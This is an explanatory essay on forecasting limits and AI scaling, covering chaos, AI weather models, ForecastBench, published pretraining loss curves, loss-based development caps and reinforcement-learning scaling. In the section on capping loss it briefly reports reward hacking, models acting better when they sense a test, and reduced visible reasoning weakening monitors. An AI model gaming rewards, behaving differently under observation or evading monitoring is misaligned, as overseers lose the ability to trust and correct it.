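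*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt that GraphCast can test Lorenz's idea. The researchers started AI weather models from nearly identical states and measured how fast the forecasts separated. In physics-based simulations, the tiniest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but in the AI models they grew slowly, at the same rate whatever their size. When small errors grow slowly, a model is easier to match to a month of weather.

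### Acting without a forecast

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, an essay on LessWrong, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue that an AI may have little room to outperform people at long-range prediction of chaotic systems. Some tasks leave little room because people already do them nearly perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, but this one is so hard that nobody can do it well. Every instrument has finite precision, and heat and quantum effects add uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can remove. Chaos amplifies that uncertainty until the details of the system's future are impossible to predict.

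They don't claim that chaos makes intelligence useless. One can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as a city's climate, without predicting its state on a given day, though even this can fail if the statistics themselves change chaotically. They also suspect that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole behaves chaotically, although individual neurons can.

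The most persuasive reply in the comments was that an agent doesn't have to predict what it can control or avoid. In an example from Heninger, good pinball players keep the ball where they can still direct it. Similarly, people deal with the weather partly by building houses that can withstand a wide range of conditions.

The growth formula shows why controlling a system takes much less precision than predicting it far ahead. If errors double every two days and an agent can measure and correct them once a day, they grow by only 41% between corrections. The agent could keep the system on course for years with forecasts that are good for a single day. Predicting the same system a year ahead without correcting it would require an initial error small enough to stay tolerable after about 180 doublings.

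Another commenter went further and called chaotic systems "steerable", because a tiny push in the right place can eventually have a large effect. To steer one, an agent would need to know the system very precisely and, in practice, keep intervening. A later reply pointed out that opponents could make this harder by correcting for disturbances they notice and by basing their decisions on random numbers the agent can't foresee. Control also requires a physical means of acting, which nobody has for diverting a hurricane, though a good three-day forecast is enough to evacuate a coast.

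Several readers objected, much as Sotala had earlier, that a limit on prediction doesn't show how far AI could surpass humans. An AI could do the work of trillions of clever people without being omniscient. Heninger and Johnson show that some forecasts are impossible, but not how close today's forecasts are to the limit.

### How much room there was in weather forecasting

Landsea and Cangialosi, who both worked at the US National Hurricane Center, observed in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?* (2018) that improvements in predicting storms' paths had slowed or perhaps stopped. In March 2025, two Google DeepMind researchers visited the centre to show its staff a new model. A specialist there who had once written a paper suggesting that path prediction might have hit its limits called the model's performance "potentially revolutionary", according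 to *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* (Meares, 2025).

Later results support him. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the pace of the previous 20 years, that gain would have taken about a decade. The model trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms.

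It has also predicted storms well in real time. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist, wrote in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through 6 September the model's predictions of storms' paths five days ahead were up to 30% more accurate than the centre's official ones. Its predictions of storm strength were only as accurate as the centre's. When Hurricane Isaias formed that October, conventional models at first predicted that it would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that the DeepMind model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

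The centre's human forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, which may explain part of the 30%. A model's forecast can swing back and forth every six hours, as DeepMind's did for Hurricane Lowell in September, and officials can't order and cancel an evacuation each time. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the centre's operations chief, Dan Brown, adds that specialists still have to judge a storm's current structure from live aircraft and satellite data.

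These gains took little compute. One of Subramanian's models, trained in about six hours on 32 graphics processors, beat the leading physics-based forecast and matched GraphCast. Its training used 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of what Chinchilla took. That figure excludes the decades of observation and physical simulation that produced the training data, which all these models depend on.

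Neural weather models also needed far less data than experts had expected. Hassanzadeh's team cites an old estimate that skilful forecasting from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. One early approach was to search the past for a day that closely resembled today and see what had followed, but a near-perfect match for the whole atmosphere almost never occurs. Neural networks don't need such a match and can forecast skilfully with about 40 years of records.

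Researchers only partly understand why machine-learning weather models do so well. DeepMind's model uses data with a resolution of 28 kilometres, much coarser than hurricane specialists had thought necessary to predict a storm's strength. Hassanzadeh's team argues that the coarseness helps, at least for large-scale weather, because a network trained without the small, fast features learns their usual effect on the large ones without reproducing their fast-growing errors. The team compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version that advances 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one that advances an hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days and behaved more like a physical simulation.

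These gains don't break Lorenz's limit, because they came in forecasts of less than two weeks ahead. Heninger and Johnson noticed that weather forecasts had improved linearly over time, and guessed that exponential growth in compute was only just keeping up with an exponentially harder problem. The AI models departed from that trend by using a different method. So while a forecasting method still has large faults, the assumption that precision grows with the logarithm of compute is a poor guide to how much compute better forecasts need.

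### Forecasting human affairs

Nobody has a formula for the forecast horizon in politics or economics, so the best available comparison is with skilled human forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) tests AI systems on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the systems can't have memorised the answers. Its first round had 1,000 questions, and members of the public and superforecasters also took part.

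On ForecastBench's version of the Brier score, a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25, half the value in Tetlock's version. At first, the typical member of the public beat every language model. About a year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* ranked the public 22nd. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year. A later update, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a gap of 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026.

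The gap between AI models and superforecasters seems to have closed a little early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. Computers have an advantage on these questions because they can look up base rates. Questions taken from prediction markets more often require judgment about one-off events, and Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on them.

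"Indistinguishable" here means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. The superforecasters' answers also date from 2024, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment because the two groups didn't answer the same questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, reasonably objected in *Not So Fast* that the models were being compared with a snapshot of human performance. The institute shares the concern and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander was slightly more cautious about the models and expected parity in about six months, though a few top superforecasters had told him they were no longer confident of winning.

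Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. Matching the superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a system can predict events better than the market.

The yearly improvement can't continue for long. If the score kept falling by 0.016 a year from 0.081, it would reach a perfect 0 in about five years, but part of the score is irreducible, as with the loss on text. Even a forecaster who knew that every event had exactly a 90% chance of happening would average 0.09. Nobody knows how large the irreducible part is for ForecastBench's mix of questions.

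We can also infer little about price from the trend, because it tracks accuracy over time rather than by compute. The leading systems do much more than query a larger model. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. Between January and July, its developers kept that basic design and improved how it gathers and organises information.

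## How lower loss turns into greater ability

A forecasting system like Cassi's can improve because its developers build better tools around the model or because the model itself predicts better. Until late 2026, outsiders could hardly tell how fast the leading models' predictions were improving, because companies kept their pretraining losses secret. Then OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs within two weeks of each other.

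### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

In November, Pachocki released the losses of 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each one as a base model, after pretraining but before any later training, on the same held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 nats a year, seven times as fast.

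thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was only slightly lower than GPT-4's almost three years earlier. OpenAI's models became far more useful over those years, so nearly all of that progress must have come from later training. Of the models in that period, only GPT-4.5, which was larger, had a clearly lower loss. At the earlier rate of improvement, getting from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken about five years.

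Anthropic's curve appeared in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The table shows some of the losses from both companies, next to each model's score on Anthropic's index of general ability. The figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

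| Model | Loss on the developer's own test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
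| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 and no published capability score. The two companies' losses can't be compared, because loss depends on the test data and on how that data is split into tokens.

The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form, a model with ability $\theta$ is expected to solve this share of a benchmark:

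$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting the formula to many models and benchmarks at once gives every model a $\theta$, even if no two of them took all the same tests. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 150 isn't twice a score of 75. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research organisation, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores don't match Epoch's public ones. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so small differences between the two companies' scores are meaningless.

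### What the curves leave out

OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and its biggest omission is training compute. Raschka said he would love to see the same plot against training FLOP. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the recent fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much came from better methods or data.

The irreducible loss is also missing, which Pachocki lists among the problems with his measure. If it is 0.6 nats on OpenAI's test code, the fall from 0.904 to 0.761 removed 47% of the reducible loss, which would take about 45 times the compute at a compute exponent of one sixth. If the irreducible loss is 0.3 nats, the same fall removed only 24% and would take about five times the compute.

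According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, who also co-wrote the 2020 paper and is now Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's compute. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, so total training compute is now a worse guide to a model's ability than its loss is. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and later training all use a lot of it.

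Some critics doubt the shape of OpenAI's curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. If a passage of code has a total loss of 90 nats, its average loss per token is 0.90 when it is split into 100 tokens, but 1.00 when it is split into 90 longer ones. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would therefore hide some progress between those two models, but it wouldn't produce a sudden fall in 2026.

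Toby Ord worries that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and newer models train on more code, which could lower their loss on code faster than on other text. The best evidence against the code explanation comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, in which Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at Aether, measured the losses of 19 openly available models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The three losses were strongly correlated, so a model that was good at predicting one kind of data was usually good at predicting the others. This makes it less likely that code alone explains the acceleration, though OpenAI's training mix could still be unusual.

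### Equal loss, unequal ability

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores span more than ten points.

The timing of improvements in loss and ability doesn't match either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its public index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That acceleration came in the middle of the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. When the loss started to fall quickly in 2026, METR found no comparable acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心.

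Still, among the 2026 Claude models in the table, a lower loss nearly always goes with a higher score, and the internal model from November has the lowest loss and the highest score. The one exception is the internal model from August, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. The newer models also had more and better later training, so the table can't show how much of the rise in scores is due to better prediction.

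Ivanov tried to separate the effect of better prediction from that of everything else. He fitted a linear formula to his 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained. The uncertainty range for that share is wide, from 35% to 75%, but the estimate suggests that better prediction and everything else contributed about equally.

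### Whether loss should limit development

The split matters for policy because Pachocki published his chart as part of a proposal that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. According to 机器之心's summary, he favours loss because it captures broad ability in one number and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It might also provide early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet, and developers can measure it before the potentially riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins.

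Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he objects to using it as a limit. His first reason, as just described, is that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 is more capable. If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would presumably put more effort into other ways of making progress, which would make the slowdown smaller.

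Kaplan's second reason is that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or format the training data differently from the test. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so they wouldn't mind. But to look weak on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its scores.

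*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but they would have more trouble with a company that switched to predicting several tokens at once, because the company might have good reasons to do so.

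The third reason is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. He cites automated audits of four models that went through later training together, which gave each a misbehaviour score (lower is better). The scores fell steadily as model size increased, from 3.19 for the smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

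Four models are thin support for such a strong claim. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to show signs of knowing that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Lower loss could also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that models with a lower loss can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or a monitoring program to read. Kaplan concedes this, but expects the monitors to improve along with the models.

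A cap could also lead to a sudden jump in ability later. Larsen and colleagues expect that companies would keep finding better training algorithms without using them. If someone then leaked the algorithms or lifted the cap, ability could return most of the way to its old trend. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) draws a similar worry from Anthropic's reply. Larsen's team still supports the proposal, because a delay is useful in itself and a flawed standard can be amended. They would prefer a proposal that also limited research on pretraining algorithms. They think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for training after pretraining to produce a superhuman AI researcher on its own.

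I think the numbers for GPT-4.5 and o3 settle the question of whether loss could be the only limit, but Pachocki didn't propose that.

Anthropic's alternative also includes loss, as an early warning. It adds capability scores measured after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies disagree mainly about how much weight to give the loss.

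### Why a small improvement can matter so much

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 tokens, but only ten of them involve a choice that decides whether the proof works. If a better model gives the right choice a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5 each time, its average loss over the proof falls by less than 0.006 nats, but its chance of making all ten choices correctly rises from 0.1% to 35%. Predicting the author's punctuation better could lower the loss by the same amount without making the model's proofs more reliable.

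The same compounding applies to any task with many steps. If a model completes each step with probability $p$, and one failure ruins the task, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. The length of task that it completes half the time is therefore

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | practically 0 |
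| 99% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 95% |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, which would look like a plateau on a chart of accuracy. But it cuts the error rate tenfold, so the model can handle tasks ten times as long. A model that almost always failed at a 500-step job would now usually succeed.

Errors compound over the steps of a task, which makes accuracy more valuable but doesn't reduce the compute needed to improve it. When the error rate per step is small, the number of steps $n$ that a model can complete with a 50% chance of making no errors is about 0.69 divided by that rate. If the error rate fell as slowly as the reducible loss does, with a compute exponent of one sixth, doubling $n$ would take 64 times the compute, and increasing it tenfold would take a million times the compute. Nobody has shown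 that step errors follow that exponent, and later training can also reduce them.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To measure execution alone, they gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers and, at each turn, the words to look up. The model only had to fetch the numbers and add them to a running total. Most of the models did a single step perfectly, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns than the smaller ones, a benefit of scale that a one-step test would have missed.

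The experiment also showed that errors aren't independent. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and long inputs were only part of the reason. When the team planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later turns. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of errors with another error. Making models larger did not fix this, but training them to reason before answering largely did. The best of these reasoning models at the time, GPT-5, could execute more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

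Other kinds of dependence make long tasks easier than the formula implies. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right in half of its tasks and 95% right in the other half. Its average is 97.45%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 8% of 100-step tasks. It would actually complete 46%, because its failures are concentrated in the harder half. Mistakes also matter less when a model can notice and repair them. A coding model that gets 99% of steps right, but catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors by running tests, is about as reliable as one that gets 99.9% right and never checks.

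### The debate about emergence

Compounding can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it.

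Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in ability often came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a ten-token answer earns credit only when every token is right, a steady rise in accuracy per token from 50% to 70% to 90% raises the score from about 0.1% to 3% to 35%. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also made image models appear to improve suddenly by choosing a stricter measure.

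This explains many of the jumps, but a user who needs the exact answer still sees a jump. A smooth loss curve also doesn't show which abilities will appear at which loss. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky made this complaint about OpenAI's chart, saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would go with which loss.

On multiple-choice tests, accuracy also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3. It gets the question right if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, and wrong if one of them has 0.4, although its loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that this weakens the link between loss and accuracy. To forecast accuracy,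 a researcher also has to forecast how probability shifts among the wrong options.

### Forecasting benchmark accuracy

OpenAI had some early success in predicting GPT-4's performance on programming problems as well as its loss. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate on a subset of HumanEval, a set of such problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But it also described a task, hindsight neglect, on which accuracy had fallen as models grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

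Researchers usually predict accuracy in two stages. They first predict the loss from compute, then predict accuracy from the loss with an S-shaped curve like the one behind the capability index. The first stage can be extremely precise, as it was in Marin's Delphi forecast. The second is fragile because a small error in the loss becomes a large error in accuracy where the curve is steep. Near the bottom of the curve, results from small models give almost no indication of where accuracy will begin to rise.

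*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often the method works. In the published results it reanalysed, accuracy improved along a simple, predictable trend only 39% of the time. On other tasks, accuracy jumped, fluctuated, got worse with scale or showed no trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

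In December 2025, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues gave a more optimistic answer in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They skipped the loss and fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to compute $C$, with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. If each tenfold increase in compute cut the left side by a third, a model that solved 50% of the problems would be followed by models that solved 63%, 73% and 81%. The law fits naturally with compounding. If a problem takes $k$ independent steps, $-\ln Q$ is $k$ times $-\ln p$, so harder problems with more steps change $A$ and leave the exponent alone.

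The direct law extrapolated better than the two-stage method, whose errors add up, on models with up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. This doesn't refute Lourie's team, because Krajewski's team used popular benchmarks and a fixed training recipe, conditions under which one would expect a regular trend. The law describes models straight out of pretraining, so it couldn't have predicted that later training would put o3 ahead of GPT-4o by 22 points.

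Hinted scaling laws, a newer method that appeared in November 2026, predicted benchmark accuracy with a median error of 4.3 percentage points, against 21 for the method it was compared with. With an error of 21 points, a model forecast to solve half the problems could actually solve 71% of them. The smaller error makes a forecast useful for planning, though still far less precise than Delphi's forecast of the loss.

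## Buying accuracy with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can make a model more accurate without lowering its pretraining loss, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3. The two main ways are to train it further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and to let it use more compute on each question, either by reasoning at length or by making many attempts.

### Learning from checked answers

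In the usual method, the model writes several solutions to the same problem and a program checks each final answer. Training then makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The model can learn from a problem if 4 of 16 solutions are right, but it learns nothing if all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, because the training signal comes from the contrast between right and wrong solutions.

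Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how accuracy grows with this kind of training. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.) Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 of them held back for testing. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

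$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

Here $R$ is the share of solutions that are correct after training with compute $C$, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, $C_{mid}$ is the compute that brings half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 65% and $B$ is 2. It reaches 47.5% at $C_{mid}$, 58% with twice that compute, 63% with four times and 64.7% with ten times. Once $C$ is well above $C_{mid}$, the remaining gap shrinks as $C^{-B}$. The team measured a $B$ of about 2 for its best recipe, so doubling the compute at that stage closes roughly three quarters of the gap. That is far steeper than anything in pretraining, but accuracy levels off well below 100%.

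The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half and put the ceiling at 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same points put the ceiling at 100%, which was clearly wrong. When the team left out more of the early points, the power law put it at 74%. Three repeat runs of a smaller experiment suggested that the ceiling estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

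The ceiling applies only to a particular model, set of problems and training recipe. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer with more numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Longer solutions and larger batches also raised it, while several other popular adjustments mostly changed how fast the model reached it. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so starting from a better base model can be the way to pass a ceiling with the least reinforcement learning compute.

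Companies reported straighter curves in 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes gains that stayed proportional to the logarithm of training over thousands of steps. The model had not been trained on reasoning traces before this stage, and it ended at 97% on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows a similar trend, with smooth gains on tasks outside the training set. These results show that the ceiling wasn't close, but they don't rule one out, because the middle of an S-shaped curve also looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis.

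*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both the S-shaped and the straight law as approximations to the same process, in which training gradually shifts a model towards strategies that work. How reliably early results predicted later ones depended on the training problems and the subject tested.

The measure also matters. Elo ratings have no upper limit, and Zheng and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute raised the rating by 224 points in one of the two games they studied and 241 in the other. On the usual chess scale, an agent with ten times its opponent's compute would win about four times in five. But in one of the games, the best model size fell for a while as compute grew, and the team argues against expecting a scaling law in every environment.

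### Many attempts at the same problem

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each attempt has a $p$ = 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeds 99.997% of the time. The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, halving with every six or seven extra attempts.

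A whole test behaves differently because its problems vary in difficulty. Suppose first that the values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing every attempt is then

$$\int_0^1 (1 - p)^k \, dp = \frac{1}{k + 1}$$

This is a power law with an exponent of 1, although the failure rate on each problem still falls exponentially. After $k$ attempts, the model has probably solved most problems with $p$ well above $1/k$, and the failures are mainly on problems with $p$ below $1/k$.

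Now suppose the test has more very hard problems, so that the share with a success rate below $p$ is $p^{0.3}$. Making ten times as many attempts lowers the threshold $1/k$ tenfold, which roughly halves the share of problems below it ($10^{0.3} \approx 2$). The table gives the average chance that every attempt fails.

| Attempts | One problem with $p$ = 10% | Test with evenly spread difficulty | Test with many very hard problems |
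|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 77% |
| 10 | 35% | 9% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.1% | 11% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern when Pythia models made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially as attempts increased, but the average across problems followed a power law. (They measured the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the average chance of failure when that chance is small.) They also proved that the power law's exponent depends only on how many problems have success rates close to zero. Researchers can therefore estimate the exponent from the spread of one-attempt success rates, which by the paper's estimate takes 100 to 10,000 times less compute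 than measuring the curve directly.

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one succeeded, as with a program that has to pass tests. Reinforcement learning can reduce the number of attempts needed by raising $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If $p$ rises from 1% to 10%, one attempt has about the same chance of success as ten had before.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at problems it used to solve occasionally. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 60% but lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 5% to 30%. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the model would almost always have solved both before training, and now it solves only one.

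When Cheng's team trained models with 12 and 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems, accuracy on one attempt usually rose while the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, one-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

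To see why, the team compared the Qwen model's solutions before and after training. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the original model could never have found these approaches, so we can't tell from this experiment whether training produced new strategies or only made rare ones common.

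### Ord's estimate

When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME problems, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer each question. Both charts had a logarithmic compute axis covering a hundredfold increase, and accuracy rose in a nearly straight line on each.

In the chart for answering questions, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. If an answer at 20% accuracy cost one cent, reaching 50% would add nine cents and going from 50% to 80% would add another 90. The gains must slow soon, since at this rate another tenfold increase would bring accuracy to 110%.

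In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* used these charts to compare using compute for reinforcement learning with using it for longer reasoning. Accuracy rose half as steeply with reinforcement learning, from about 33% to 66%. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times the training compute, or 100 times the compute per answer. A later OpenAI chart supported this, showing accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold across the training of o1 and o3.

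Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. Two earlier estimates had equated a hundredfold increase in training compute, about one GPT generation, with a thousandfold increase in compute per answer. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as compute per answer does, matching one generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

The early gains took little extra compute because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it for R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord thought that xAI had already reached equal amounts with Grok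 4 and that other companies were close.

He also argued that most of the benefit came from making longer reasoning useful. He compared Claude 3.6 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model probably derived from it. At equal length, the newer model was only somewhat better. It gained much more from chains of reasoning about 30 times longer, which add to the cost of every answer.

### How well the estimate has held up

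One commenter on Ord's essay objected that his comparison covers only problems that both methods can solve. Longer reasoning eventually stops helping, and more training can raise the level at which that happens. GPT-5 is far better than GPT-4 when both can reason at length. Ord replied that users benefit only if they pay for the longer reasoning.

Another commenter questioned Ord's explanation for the shallow slope. Ord had pointed out that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining, because the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether its answer was right. But a constant disadvantage would shift the line on a logarithmic chart without making it less steep. The slope would change only if the disadvantage grew during training.

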